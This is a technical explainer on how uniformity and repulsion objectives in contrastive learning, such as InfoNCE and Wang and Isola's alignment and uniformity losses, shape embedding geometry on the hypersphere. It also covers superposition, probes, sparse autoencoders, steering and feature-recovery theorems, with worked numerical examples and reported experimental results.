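# How uniformity and repulsion objectives on hyperspheres shape feature geometry and interpretability

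## Points on a sphere, feature directions and what makes a representation readable

Many neural networks that handle images or text turn each input into a vector, a list of a few hundred or a few thousand numbers, on the surface of a sphere. During training, an objective pulls the vectors of related inputs together and pushes the vectors of all other inputs apart. This repulsion spreads the data over the sphere, and researchers call the evenness of the spread uniformity. Interpretability is the attempt to find out what a network's internal numbers represent. People look for concepts such as "dog" or "indoors" in the vectors that this training has spread out, or in closely related vectors. Whether the spreading helps them find these concepts depends largely on geometry.

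### From input to embedding

An encoder is the main body of such a network. *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (Chen, Kornblith and colleagues, 2020) sets out a layout that recurs in most of the work on images. Its method, SimCLR, makes two altered copies of each photograph by random cropping, colour distortion and blurring. The encoder turns each copy into 2,048 numbers, the representation. A small extra network, the projector, turns the representation into 128 numbers, the embedding. The contrastive training loss, which compares matching pairs with non-matching ones, is computed only on the embeddings. After training, SimCLR discards the projector, and later tasks use the representation.

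The discarded projector matters more than its small size suggests. Chen and colleagues found that a simple classifier did better by more than 10% on the representation than on the embedding. They also trained small networks to tell how far an image had been rotated. These networks were right 67.6% of the time when given the representation, but only 25.6% when given the projector's output, and guessing would score 25%. The projector had removed information that the representation still held. So a geometric property that a loss enforces on embeddings need not hold in the representations one step earlier, which are the vectors people usually study.

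Before comparing two embeddings, SimCLR divides each by its own length. Every embedding then has length 1 and lies on the unit hypersphere, the set of all vectors of length 1 in a space of d dimensions. Once length is gone, only direction can differ, and the cosine of the angle between two vectors captures the whole difference. Distance adds nothing to it, because for unit vectors u and v

‖u − v‖² = 2 − 2 u·v,

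and the dot product u·v is the cosine.

Wang and Isola (2020), in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere*, give several reasons for scaling vectors to a fixed length. It makes training more stable. It also prevents a network from sharpening the loss's probabilities by lengthening its vectors without changing their directions. A tight cluster on a sphere forms a cap that a plane can separate from everything else, so a linear classifier can pick it out. In SimCLR, the scaling raised accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, from about 57% to 64.4%. That gain depended on the temperature, the number that divides the cosines inside the loss. At a temperature of 1, the scaled version reached only 58.0%.

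### How much room a sphere has

The cosine between two random unit vectors in d dimensions has mean 0 and variance 1/d, so intuition from the globe is unreliable when d is large. If we rotate the space so that one vector points at the north pole, the cosine is the first coordinate of the other vector. Its mean is zero because north and south are equally likely. Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026) derive the variance in *Mathematics of Data Science* from the fact that the squares of a unit vector's d coordinates add up to 1. By symmetry, these squares all have the same average, so each averages 1/d, which is the variance because the mean is zero.

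In three dimensions, the cosine between two points drawn uniformly at random from the sphere has a standard deviation of 0.58, and every value from −1 to 1 is equally likely. At d = 768, a common size for encoders, the standard deviation is about 0.036, and 99.7% of random pairs have a cosine between −0.108 and 0.108, which puts them within about six degrees of perpendicular. It was already folklore that random high-dimensional vectors are almost always nearly orthogonal, and Cai, Fan and Jiang (2013) proved exact limit laws for this in *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres*.

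Large deviations are rarer still. Bandeira and colleagues show that for large d, the chance of a cosine above √(ρ/d) in absolute value is at most e^(−ρ/3). With ρ = 30 and d = 768, fewer than one pair in 20,000 has a cosine beyond 0.2. An exercise in the same book extends the argument to n random points. With high probability, no pair among them has a dot product above √(7 ln n / (d − 1)). For 32,000 points in 768 dimensions, the bound is about 0.31. So although a 768-dimensional space can hold at most 768 directions at exact right angles to each other, it can hold tens of thousands that come fairly close. The usual measure of how close they come is coherence, the largest absolute cosine between any two different directions in a set.

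All of this applies to random vectors, but real embeddings are not random. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026), a study of text search, uses the band of ±0.108 to judge whether alignment is unusual, but warns that the embeddings of real search models are anisotropic, meaning that they are spread unevenly across directions. Among such embeddings, a cosine of 0.2 may be ordinary. The study therefore adds a second test, which randomly reverses the measured differences between human and machine-written passages and checks how much alignment remains in the same set of embeddings.

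### Concepts as directions

A feature direction is a direction in the representation space that represents one concept. The best-known example comes from word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen", as though one direction represented gender and another royalty. Under the linear representation hypothesis, which generalises this example, networks represent features as directions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives each feature i a direction Wᵢ and describes a vector in which several features are present at strengths x₁, x₂ and so on as the sum x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + … . The hypothesis concerns only how the network represents an answer. Computing that answer, such as whether a photograph contains a dog, may take many nonlinear layers.

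Under the strong version of the hypothesis, every concept has such a direction; under the weak version, some do. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) find good support for the weak version and enough counterexamples to treat the hypothesis as a useful approximation. For example, language models arrange the days of the week in order around a circle, which a single direction cannot represent.

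Feature directions sometimes coincide with single coordinates of the vector. Elhage and colleagues argue that this is likely only when there is a privileged basis, meaning that something in the network treats the coordinate axes differently from other directions. A function applied to each coordinate separately treats the axes differently, but a loss built from cosines doesn't, because rotating all the vectors together leaves every cosine unchanged.

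In superposition, a representation has more feature directions than dimensions. The directions cannot all be at right angles, so each active feature slightly changes the readings along others. If k features are active at strength 1 in random directions in d dimensions, this interference has a standard deviation of about √(k/d) along any other direction. With eight active features in 768 dimensions, that is 0.10, which is small enough to ignore or filter out. With 200, it is 0.51, which is too large for the reading to be of much use. Superposition is therefore useful only when features are sparse, meaning that few are active at once.

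*Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) combines these ideas into a formal definition of the linear representation hypothesis. A representation satisfies the hypothesis if it is a weighted sum of vectors from a fixed dictionary, with at most k nonzero weights. The dictionary must have far more entries than the space has dimensions, and its coherence must be below some small ε. This definition is stricter than that of Elhage and colleagues, which allows a representation to be linear without superposition.

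Small toy networks store features in superposition, but it is still a hypothesis that large language models do too, as Barez and colleagues stress. The usual evidence is that single neurons respond to several unrelated concepts, but this can happen even when a network has enough neurons to give each feature its own. The success of methods that extract features from large models is not conclusive either, because these methods can return interpretable features even where no superposition exists.

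### Probes, sparse autoencoders and steering

The simplest way to look for a concept is a linear probe, a classifier trained on labeled representations. For a yes-or-no concept, it multiplies the representation by a learned direction, adds a constant and checks the sign. "Readable" here means that a plane separates the inputs that have the concept from those that lack it. The SimCLR accuracy figures above are probe results of this kind, with ImageNet's categories as the concepts. A probe can find only the concepts that its labels cover, and its success does not prove that the network uses the information. Barez and colleagues recommend training the same probe on randomly assigned labels as a control, to see how much of its accuracy remains.

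A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It rewrites each representation h as a sum of a few vectors, called atoms, from a large learned dictionary D. In its basic form, training minimises the average over many inputs of

‖h − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁, where z = σ(Wh + b).

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second adds up the sizes of the weights in z, and λ sets how strongly this term pushes most of them to zero. The encoder computes z from h using W, b and a simple nonlinear function σ. To interpret an atom, people look at the inputs on which it is most active and try to name what those inputs share. An SAE makes a representation readable to the extent that a few atoms can reconstruct it and each atom is monosemantic, meaning it responds to only one concept.

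The formula doesn't guarantee that the atoms are the directions the network uses. According to Barez and colleagues, two SAEs that differ only in their random starting point often share fewer than half of their features. Geometry is part of the reason. In theory, dictionary learning can recover the true directions when their coherence is low. When directions crowd together, several sparse sums give the same vector, and we can't tell from the data which one is correct.

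Steering uses a direction to change a network's behaviour. A researcher picks a direction v, often the average representation of inputs that show some behaviour minus the average of inputs that do not, and replaces h with h + αv while the network runs. If the output changes as expected, the direction is readable in the sense that it can be used to influence what the network does. Directions of this kind can make a chat model refuse harmless requests or stop refusing harmful ones. They can also fail on new kinds of input and disturb other features. Part of that disturbance follows from the geometry. If v and another direction w both have length 1, adding αv changes the reading along w by α times the cosine of the angle between them.

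A representation can be readable in one of the three senses but not in another. A probe may find a concept that no later layer uses, in which case steering along the probe's direction does nothing. An SAE may split a concept across a dozen atoms even though a probe can read it from a single direction.

### Repelling inputs and repelling directions

Low coherence among feature directions would help with both extraction and steering, but a loss that spreads embeddings evenly need not produce it. Wang and Isola's uniformity loss spreads out the embeddings of individual inputs, such as photographs, while coherence is measured between the atoms of a dictionary, each of which represents a concept that many photographs may share. The two cases are easy to confuse because both involve keeping unit vectors apart, and the mathematics is the same. Wang and Isola relate their loss to Thomson's 1904 problem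 of how electrons on a sphere arrange themselves to minimise their energy, and Fel and colleagues invoke the same problem for dictionary atoms. A method can also repel the concepts directly. Barez and colleagues describe recent work that fine-tunes a language model together with an SAE and forces the atoms towards right angles.

Ten labelled images in three dimensions show that the first kind of repulsion does not produce the second. Five photographs of cats and five of dogs are placed on a sphere of radius 1, with one at each pole, four on a ring 0.4 above the equatorial plane, and four on a ring 0.4 below it, turned by 45 degrees relative to the first ring. Every pair of points is at least 64 degrees apart, so the points are spread nearly as evenly as ten points can be.

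If the cats have the five upper places, a probe can use height alone to separate them from the dogs without mistakes. If we shuffle the photographs among the same ten places so that cats take both poles and dogs take two opposite places on the upper ring, no plane can separate the species, because the point midway between those two dogs lies on the line joining the two polar cats. The ten places have not moved, so a repulsion term that depends only on the cosines between them has the same value as before. If a trained encoder puts cats near cats, something other than repulsion is responsible. The attraction between two crops of one photograph is not directly responsible either, because it never links one cat photograph to another.

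The photographs in the readable arrangement can also be given a second label, indoors or outdoors. Four of the cats and one dog were photographed indoors; the remaining cat, on the upper ring, and the other four dogs were outdoors. The indoor dog is on the lower ring, 135 degrees of longitude from the outdoor cat. If each feature direction is the difference between two group averages, both labels are perfectly readable, but the cosine between "cat" and "indoors" is 0.73, an angle of only 43 degrees. Steering a dog picture one unit towards "indoors" therefore also moves it 0.73 units towards "cat". The directions are this close, even though the photographs are about as far apart as they can get, because the cats in this collection are mostly indoors. The overlap reflects a real regularity in the data, so it isn't obvious that a penalty should remove it.

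A representation can also be easy to read but score poorly on uniformity. Suppose the ten photographs show four cats, three dogs and three horses, and each species sits at a single point on its own one of three perpendicular axes. Twelve of the 45 pairs of photographs coincide, so a uniformity loss gives the arrangement a poor score. Yet the three feature directions have a coherence of zero, and a probe classifies every photograph correctly.

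## The alignment and uniformity losses

Many encoders learn to push the embeddings of different inputs apart by training on InfoNCE, a contrastive loss introduced in 2018. Wang and Isola worked out which arrangements of points on the hypersphere minimise this loss. They found that when training compares each input with very many others, the loss separates into one part that pulls related inputs together and another that spreads the embeddings evenly. They then wrote a simple loss for each part.

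### InfoNCE term by term

Each term of the loss involves a positive pair (x, y), such as two crops of one photograph, and M negatives x₁⁻, x₂⁻ and so on, which are other inputs picked at random. The encoder f turns each of them into a unit vector. InfoNCE is the average, over many such draws, of

−log [ exp(f(x)·f(y)/τ) / ( exp(f(x)·f(y)/τ) + Σᵢ exp(f(xᵢ⁻)·f(y)/τ) ) ].

The dot products are cosines, and τ is the temperature. The fraction is the probability of picking the right partner for y from M + 1 candidates, if each candidate's chance is proportional to the exponential of its similarity to y.

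Suppose τ is 0.5, the partner has a cosine of 0.9 with y, and two negatives have cosines of 0.1 and −0.3. The three exponentials are 6.05, 1.22 and 0.55, so the fraction is 0.77 and the loss is 0.26. If the nearer negative's cosine rises to 0.5, the fraction drops to 0.65 and the loss rises to 0.43. Training can lower the loss again by moving that negative away from y or by bringing the partner closer.

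Expanding the logarithm splits the loss into the sum of an attraction term, −f(x)·f(y)/τ, and a repulsion term, the logarithm of the denominator. The two terms are not quite independent, because the positive pair's cosine appears in both.

The "Info" in InfoNCE refers to an older explanation of the loss, which is that minimising it maximises a lower bound on the information two crops share. Wang and Isola set this explanation aside because tighter bounds often give worse representations.

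### Measuring closeness and spread separately

The alignment loss is the average of ‖f(x) − f(y)‖^α over positive pairs, usually with α = 2. An encoder f that maps every input to the same point has a loss of zero, the minimum, so this loss is useless on its own.

The uniformity loss takes two inputs x and y independently from the data and computes

log E[ exp(−t‖f(x) − f(y)‖²) ],

where E is the average over all such pairs and t is a positive constant, usually 2. Lower values mean a more even spread. At t = 2 the exponential is 1 for two coincident points, 0.018 for two perpendicular ones and 0.0003 for two opposite ones. Close pairs therefore dominate the average. Separating a coincident pair helps a great deal, while pushing a perpendicular pair further apart hardly matters.

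The exponential may look like an unnecessary complication, but the average cosine would not do. For independent draws it equals the squared length of the mean embedding, so any distribution with zero mean attains the minimum. Half the data could sit at the north pole and half at the south. The average squared distance is 2 minus twice the average cosine and has the same defect. (Wang and Isola say this of Euclidean distances in general, but it holds only for squared ones. The plain distance averages 1 for the two poles and 1.27 for an even circle.)

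Four points on a circle make the difference concrete. In a square, four of the six pairs are perpendicular and two are opposite, so at t = 2 the uniformity loss is

log[(4e⁻⁴ + 2e⁻⁸)/6] ≈ −4.40.

If two points sit at each of two opposite poles, two pairs coincide and four are opposite, which gives

log[(2 + 4e⁻⁸)/6] ≈ −1.10.

The average cosine is −1/3 in both cases and the average squared distance is 2.67 in both.

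For a perfectly uniform distribution in m dimensions, the value at t = 2 is about −4 + 8/m when m is large, or −3.94 for 128 dimensions. This is close to −4 because nearly all pairs are nearly perpendicular. The approximation fails on the circle, where the exact value is −1.58, the minimum for any distribution there. The square's −4.40 is below this minimum only because the calculation left out the pairing of each point with itself. With those pairs included, the value is −1.35. Wang and Isola's code also leaves them out, and they warn that such estimates can fall below the theoretical minimum.

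Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *Rethinking The Uniformity Metric in Self-Supervised Learning* that leaving out self-pairs makes the loss change when the data is duplicated. Duplicating every point of the square raises its loss from −4.40 to −1.87, although the distribution is the same. They also show that adding coordinates that are zero for every input leaves the loss unchanged, so a low loss is weak evidence that an encoder uses all its dimensions.

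### Electrons, pollen grains and neurons

The uniformity loss is related to older problems about spreading points on a sphere. Thomson's electron problem minimizes the sum of 1/distance over all pairs. In 1930 the botanist Pieter Tammes, studying the pores on pollen grains, asked how to place points so that the smallest distance between any two is as large as possible. Both problems belong to the family of Riesz energies, which sum 1/distanceˢ over all pairs. Thomson's problem is the case s = 1, and Tammes's is the limit as s grows, because the closest pair then outweighs all the others. *Keep your distance* (Tokarchuk, Bakker and Niculae, 2025) shows that the Gaussian energy inside the uniformity loss has the same limit as t grows. It also shows that at a fixed t this energy equals a standard squared distance between the data's distribution and the uniform one, plus a constant, which makes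 the loss meaningful for a finite set of points.

The same energies can also spread out lines through the sphere's center, with opposite points counted as the same. *Learning towards Minimum Hyperspherical Energy* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2018) treats the weight vectors of a network's neurons as points on the sphere and adds their Riesz energy as a penalty. For two neurons in the plane, this energy is lowest when the weight vectors point in opposite directions. Liu and colleagues consider such a pair redundant, so for hidden layers they propose a variant that adds a mirror image −w for every weight vector w. The energy is then lowest when the two weight vectors are at right angles. Coherence also treats w and −w as equivalent, because it uses the absolute cosine. There is no reason to do this in a loss on embeddings, since two photographs embedded at opposite poles are as distinct as they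 can be.

In *Regularizing Neural Networks via Minimizing Hyperspherical Energy*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2019) report that these energies become difficult to minimise directly as the number of dimensions grows, so they first project the neurons into fewer dimensions.

Spreading directions widely doesn't guarantee accuracy either. Tokarchuk and colleagues gave each of 200 image classes a fixed target direction in 200 dimensions and trained a classifier to map images to these targets. Minimising the Gaussian energy put the directions about 90.3 degrees apart, the widest spacing that 200 directions can have, and accuracy was 34.5%. An objective that only pushed each direction away from its nearest neighbour gave a smaller minimum angle, about 89 degrees, but higher accuracy, 43.3%.

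### What InfoNCE becomes with infinitely many negatives

The denominator of InfoNCE grows as negatives are added, so Wang and Isola subtract log M from the loss. They prove that for a fixed temperature the result converges, as M goes to infinity, to

−(1/τ) E[f(x)·f(y)] + E[ log E′ exp(f(x⁻)·f(x)/τ) ],

where the inner average E′ runs over negatives x⁻ and the outer one over inputs x. The attraction term is at its minimum exactly when the encoder is perfectly aligned, meaning that both members of every positive pair have the same embedding. If some encoder can make the embeddings exactly uniform on the hypersphere, then such encoders, and no others, minimise the repulsion term.

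The convergence follows from the law of large numbers. Subtracting log M divides the denominator by M, which turns the sum over negatives into an average. The positive pair's term in the denominator is also divided by M, so it vanishes as M grows.

The harder step is to show that the repulsion term leads to uniformity. For any point u on the hypersphere, let U(u) be the average of exp(u·v/τ) over all embeddings v, which measures how crowded the neighbourhood of u is. The repulsion term is the average of log U over the data. In an optimal arrangement, U must be the same wherever there are data, because otherwise moving some data slightly away from crowded places would lower the term. When U is constant, the repulsion term equals the logarithm of U's average. Since u·v = 1 − ‖u − v‖²/2, this is 1/τ plus the uniformity loss with t = 1/(2τ).

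The uniform distribution minimises the uniformity loss. Any distribution can be written as the uniform one plus a deviation that is positive where the data are denser than uniform, negative where they are sparser, and zero in total. The average Gaussian potential is then the sum of three parts: one from the uniform distribution, one from the deviation, and a cross term between them. By symmetry, the uniform distribution produces the same potential at every point of the sphere, so the cross term is zero. The deviation's part is positive unless the deviation is zero, because the Gaussian is strictly positive definite. The cosine is not, which is why the two-pole arrangement can reach the minimum average cosine without being uniform.

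Since t = 1/(2τ), the usual t = 2 corresponds to a temperature of 0.25. Lower temperatures mean larger t and concentrate the repulsion on near neighbours. A later section discusses how this affects clusters.

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Gaussianization*, restate the theorem to show that an imperfect encoder's limiting loss exceeds the minimum by exactly the alignment loss (with α = 2) divided by 2τ, plus a uniformity excess that is zero only for the uniform distribution. They also show that an idealised form of LeJEPA, a method that trains embeddings to follow a prescribed distribution instead of contrasting inputs, leads to the same arrangement of directions.

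### Finite data and finite batches

The theorem assumes f can be any function, but a real network can compute only some functions. It also assumes the data is varied enough to cover the sphere. If the photographs vary in fewer ways than the sphere has dimensions, no well-behaved encoder can spread them over the whole sphere.

No encoder can be both perfectly aligned and perfectly uniform on crops of a finite set of photographs. With N photographs, perfect alignment puts all the crops of each photograph at a single point, so the embeddings occupy at most N points. A uniform distribution covers the whole sphere and puts no weight on any single point. The conflict eases as N grows, because the arrangements of N points that minimize the uniformity loss approach the uniform distribution, as Wang and Isola show.

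The number of negatives, M, is also finite. The gap between the actual loss and its limit shrinks at least as fast as 1/√M, but the constants in the proof depend heavily on the temperature τ. One part of the bound is e^(2/τ)/M. With 65,536 negatives, a number used in practice, that part is 0.0008 at a temperature of 0.5. At 0.07, a common setting, it is about 39 million, which makes the bound too loose to be useful, though the true gap may still be small.

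Koromilas, Bouritsas and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Mini-Batch and Asymptotic Analysis in Contrastive Learning*, solve the problem exactly for a single batch of at most d + 1 positive pairs in d dimensions. InfoNCE and SimCLR's version of it then have the same optimal arrangement, in which the two members of each pair coincide and the pairs sit at the corners of a regular simplex, all equally far apart. For four pairs in three dimensions, this is a tetrahedron. But each training step draws a new batch, so training minimises the average loss over batches, and a large dataset cannot form a simplex in all of them at once. For InfoNCE this average depends on batch size, and Koromilas and colleagues identify its minimisers only in the limit of infinitely large batches. At the opposite extreme, with a single negative, Wang and Isola show that perfectly aligned and uniform encoders are again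 the exact minimisers, provided that such encoders exist.

### The experiments of 2020

To test whether alignment and uniformity matter in practice, Wang and Isola trained 523 encoders without labels: 306 on STL-10 (small photographs), 64 on NYU-Depth-V2 (indoor scenes), 45 on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, and 108 on sentences from BookCorpus (a collection of books). They used weighted mixtures of the InfoNCE, alignment and uniformity losses, and varied the temperature, batch size and number of dimensions. For BookCorpus, a positive pair was two neighbouring sentences instead of two crops.

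They plotted each encoder by its alignment and uniformity losses and coloured each point by the encoder's performance on a downstream task. On STL-10 and NYU-Depth-V2, the best encoders had low values of both losses. The other two datasets showed the same trend.

To test whether alignment and uniformity cause good performance or only correlate with it, Wang and Isola took an STL-10 encoder trained at a poor temperature, 2.5, and continued training it on the new losses. Accuracy rose steadily when they optimised both properties, but optimising only one worsened the other and lowered accuracy. In encoders trained from scratch, the relative weights of the two losses mattered little until alignment outweighed uniformity by about four to one. With far more weight on alignment, the encoder mapped all inputs to one point.

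The alignment and uniformity losses also worked as a replacement for InfoNCE on images, but not on text. The table compares the best encoder of each kind.

| Data and task | InfoNCE alone | Alignment and uniformity alone |
|---|---|---|
| STL-10, image class | 80.46% | 81.15% |
| NYU-Depth-V2, depth error (lower is better) | 0.7024 | 0.7014 |
| ImageNet, 100 classes | 72.80% | 74.60% |
| ImageNet, all classes | 67.5% | 67.69% |
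| BookCorpus, sentiment of film reviews | 77.51% | 73.76% |
| BookCorpus, sentiment of product reviews | 83.86% | 80.95% |

Among the image results, only the gain on the 100-class subset is large. The depth errors are nearly equal, and one layer earlier InfoNCE had a slightly lower error, 0.7575 against 0.7592. On sentences, InfoNCE scored about three to four points higher.

The advantage on images was larger in small batches. With 16 positive pairs per batch on STL-10, the two direct losses reached 74.7% accuracy, against 70.5% for the better of two InfoNCE temperatures. This fits a result by Koromilas and colleagues, who showed that the expected value of a loss does not depend on batch size if the loss is built from plain averages of a pairwise function, like the average inside the uniformity loss. But the direct losses also need a reasonable number of pairs, as their accuracy was only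 19.3% with two per batch.

These experiments measured accuracy, not interpretability in the wider sense. The linear classifiers are probes, so they test one limited kind of readability, but Wang and Isola did not extract unlabelled concepts, measure the angles between feature directions or try steering. They computed the two losses on the final embeddings, while several of the accuracy tests used earlier layers. On STL-10, a linear classifier reached 84.43% on an earlier layer and 81.15% on the embeddings.

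### Perfect scores with useless embeddings

Good scores on both losses do not even guarantee that a probe will succeed. Zhang, Wang and Wang (2025), in *An Augmentation Overlap Theory of Contrastive Learning*, construct positive pairs for which an encoder is perfectly aligned and perfectly uniform, yet a classifier on its output does no better than guessing. *Understanding Contrastive Learning Requires Incorporating Inductive Biases* (2022) gives a proof similar to the example of shuffled cats and dogs in the previous section. If no altered copy of one photograph could also be a copy of another, an encoder can swap the embeddings of whole photographs without changing the contrastive loss. When there are enough photographs relative to the number of dimensions, at least one swap leaves a linear classifier with a very high error rate.

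Real crops do overlap, and Zhang and colleagues argue that this is why contrastive training groups objects of the same class. Close crops of two different cars may both show little more than a tyre. An encoder that varies smoothly gives the two tyres nearly the same embedding, and alignment pulls each tyre's embedding towards those of other crops of the same car, so the two cars end up close together. The choice of alterations matters as much as the loss. Crops that are too mild leave the cars unconnected, but if crops are so severe that a fragment of a car looks like a fragment of a pen, alignment pulls cars and pens together as well.

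## What a uniform embedding encodes: factors up to a rotation, and features left out

The choice of positive pairs also affects which properties of an image the embeddings record. Two theorems from 2021 reach different but compatible conclusions about this, because they assume different things about what the two images in a pair share and how much there is to encode. Under the first theorem's assumptions, an encoder that minimises InfoNCE recovers every underlying factor of the data, up to an unknown rotation. The second theorem shows that an encoder canிreach the minimum while discarding a feature completely.

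### Recovering the factors

The optimistic result comes from Zimmermann, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process*. They assume that each image arises from a few factors, such as an object's position and colour, through an unknown process that never produces the same image from two different settings. The factors form a vector z of length 1, and across all images these vectors cover the hypersphere uniformly. The partner of an image has factors z̃ that follow a von Mises–Fisher distribution, which is the counterpart of a bell curve on a sphere. Its density is proportional to

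exp(κ z·z̃),

so it is highest at z and falls off equally in all directions. A larger κ keeps partners closer together.

Under these assumptions, and with infinitely many negatives, an encoder that minimises InfoNCE maps the factors z to the embedding Az, where A is an orthogonal matrix (a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection).

The proof treats the encoder as a guess about which images are partners. Write h(z) for the embedding of the image with factors z. The guess is that partners have a density proportional to exp(h(z)·h(z̃)/τ). In the limit, InfoNCE equals the cross-entropy between the true distribution of partners and this guess, plus a constant, and cross-entropy is smallest when the two distributions match. If κ = 1/τ, they match only when h(z)·h(z̃) = z·z̃ for all z and z̃, so the encoder preserves every angle. (For other values of κ, Zimmermann and colleagues let the encoder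 rescale its output.)

A map that preserves every angle on the sphere must be orthogonal. If we take one factor vector along each coordinate axis, their embeddings are also at right angles to each other, so they can serve as a new set of axes. The coordinates of any other embedding along these axes are its dot products with them, which equal the original factors.

Zimmermann and colleagues tested the theorem on artificial data with ten factors, using a random but invertible network to turn the factors into observations. After training, a linear regression between the embeddings and the true factors explained 99.4% of the variance, compared with 67.0% for the raw observations. Violating several of the theorem's assumptions made little difference. The score was 99.9% when partners were far more concentrated than the loss assumed, and when they followed a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper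 peak. It was 99.0% when the factors themselves were not uniform. But it fell steeply once the factors as a whole were more concentrated than the partners around a single observation, because positive pairs were then no more alike than random ones.

Factors were harder to recover from rendered images. For a dataset called 3DIdent, Zimmermann and colleagues produced 250,000 pictures of an object under a spotlight, with ten known factors for position, rotation, colour and lighting. These factors filled a box instead of a sphere. A contrastive loss adapted to the box recovered 96.7% of the variance, but the usual unit-length embeddings recovered only 65.7%. The figure fell to 45.5% when the pairs came from SimCLR's alterations, which are closer to ordinary practice than controlled changes to the factors.

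*Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (2024) proves, under its own assumptions about the data, that networks trained as ordinary classifiers also recover the factors up to a linear map, so linear recovery is not limited to losses that push inputs apart.

### Reaching the minimum without a feature

In *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?*, Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021) assume that images have several independent features. Each feature is uniformly distributed on its own hypersphere, which has the same dimension as the embedding hypersphere. Two altered copies of an image share all of its features.

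An encoder can minimise the loss by copying one feature, such as colour, to the output and ignoring everything else, including shape. Both copies of an image have the same colour, so alignment is perfect. The colours are uniformly distributed, so the embeddings are too. An encoder that copies shape and ignores colour does equally well. Robinson and colleagues call a feature suppressed when the distribution of embeddings stays the same whatever value the feature takes.

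To see whether this happens in practice, they trained encoders with SimCLR on two datasets whose features they controlled. Trifeature contains 100,000 simple images, each with one of ten colours, ten shapes and ten textures. STL-digits consists of STL-10 photographs with copies of a handwritten digit pasted over them. They then tested whether a linear classifier could predict each feature from the trained encoder's output.

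Across 33 encoders trained on Trifeature, a lower InfoNCE loss went with better readout of colour but worse readout of shape and texture. Colour is an easy feature, meaning that a linear classifier can already read it well from an untrained network. Across 7 encoders trained on STL-digits, a lower loss went with better readout of the digit and worse readout of the object in the photograph. At the settings that made partners easiest to pick out, the classifier recognised objects less accurately after training than before.

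The encoders behind these correlations differed in temperature and in how strongly training favoured negatives that resemble the input, but Robinson and colleagues computed every loss at a temperature of 0.5. An encoder trained at a much lower temperature may have a high loss partly because it was trained to minimise a different function. The results therefore don't establish that shape becomes less readable as the loss falls within a single training run. They do qualify Wang and Isola's finding that encoders with low alignment and uniformity losses perform best, since the best encoder depends on which feature the task needs.

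Other experiments also found that contrastive training can suppress features. *Zero-Flow Encoders* (2026) added a different watermark to one corner of each photograph in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. SimCLR's loss quickly dropped to zero because the watermark alone was enough to match two views of the same photograph, so learning features of dogs or horses could do little to lower it further. *Learning the Unlearned* (2024) found severe feature suppression in SimCLR and a milder form in MoCo-v2, a related contrastive method. *Demonstrating and Reducing Shortcuts in Vision-Language Representation Learning* (2024) reports that contrastive training on images paired with captions relies mainly on the few easily detected features that an image and its caption share.

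Robinson and colleagues also proved that if partners and negatives all have the same shape, every encoder that minimises the loss suppresses shape. This may explain why harder negatives only improve one feature at the expense of another. When negatives match the input in colour, colour can't be used to tell them apart, so the encoder learns to represent shape better and colour worse. Their remedy makes the comparison harder without changing the images, by subtracting a small amount from the partner's cosine and adding the same amount to each negative's. On Trifeature, this improved the readout of colour, shape and texture together at all three temperatures they tried.

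### Why both theorems hold

Part of the difference comes from the embedding's capacity. Zimmermann and colleagues give the embedding exactly as many dimensions as there are factors, so it can hold a faithful copy of them. In Robinson and colleagues' setting, each feature is a point on the hypersphere in 128 dimensions and has 127 degrees of freedom, so three features have 381. A continuous encoder cannot fit all three into an embedding with only 127, and the loss is the same whichever feature it keeps.

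The positive pairs also differ. When partners vary slightly in every factor, how often two images are paired indicates how far apart their factors are, and an encoder must reproduce those distances to minimize the loss. Pairs that agree exactly in every feature contain no such information, and a single feature is enough to identify the partner.

Zaliaduonis, Putzky and colleagues (2026) studied cases between these in *The Loss Is Not Enough*. Their diversity condition requires that an image's partner can fall in any region of factor space that the data occupy. The von Mises–Fisher distribution satisfies this condition because its density is positive everywhere. When alterations leave some factors unchanged, the condition fails, and the paper proves that a distorting encoder then has a lower loss than any rotation.

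The distorting encoder slightly shrinks the factors that vary between partners and rescales the result to length 1. This brings partners closer, which improves alignment in proportion to the amount of shrinking. Uniformity gets worse, but only very slightly for a small distortion, because it started at its optimum.

A flexible encoder can ignore the factors that vary between partners and spread the fixed ones over the whole hypersphere, which gives perfect alignment and perfect uniformity. This is feature suppression again, in a setting very close to that of Zimmermann and colleagues. It may also explain why recovery failed so badly in the experiments of Zaliaduonis and colleagues, who used a sphere in three dimensions and held one coordinate fixed between partners. For four of five ways of generating observations, the share of variance that a linear map recovered fell from at least 0.99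 to between 0.05 and 0.25. For the fifth, it fell to 0.72, with wide variation between runs.

An encoder designed to mirror the generating process brought the score back to at least 0.88. Nobody knows that process for real images, but convolutional networks build in some facts about pictures, such as the importance of nearby pixels. On CIFAR-10, a convolutional network outperformed a network without such structure, and the gap widened when Zaliaduonis and colleagues left out cropping. The experiment measured only how well a probe could predict the object class, because CIFAR-10 has no list of true factors.

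### Alterations that change some factors more than others

Real alterations rarely hold a factor exactly fixed or change all factors equally. In *InfoNCE*, Rusak, Reizinger and colleagues (2024) point out that a severe crop changes some factors drastically, while blurring changes sharpness moderately and leaves the object's class unchanged. They simulated ten factors, five of which varied more between partners than the others. After ordinary InfoNCE training, a linear map recovered almost nothing about those five.

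AnInfoNCE, a modified version of the InfoNCE loss, compares embeddings by a weighted distance and learns a weight for each coordinate. Coordinates that vary a lot between the two members of a positive pair get small weights, so the encoder can keep them without a large alignment penalty. In an experiment with computer-generated digits whose ten factors all varied to different degrees, AnInfoNCE recovered 99.7% of the variance, compared with 77.4% for InfoNCE.

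Rusak and colleagues could not measure recovery of the true factors on real photographs, so they tested whether a linear classifier could tell which alterations an image had undergone, such as a change of brightness or hue. Guessing would be right half the time. The table gives accuracies for the representation before the projector.

| Data and loss | Object class | Alterations, average |
|---|---|---|
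| CIFAR-10, InfoNCE | 90.9% | 57.7% |
| CIFAR-10, AnInfoNCE | 88.4% | 80.5% |
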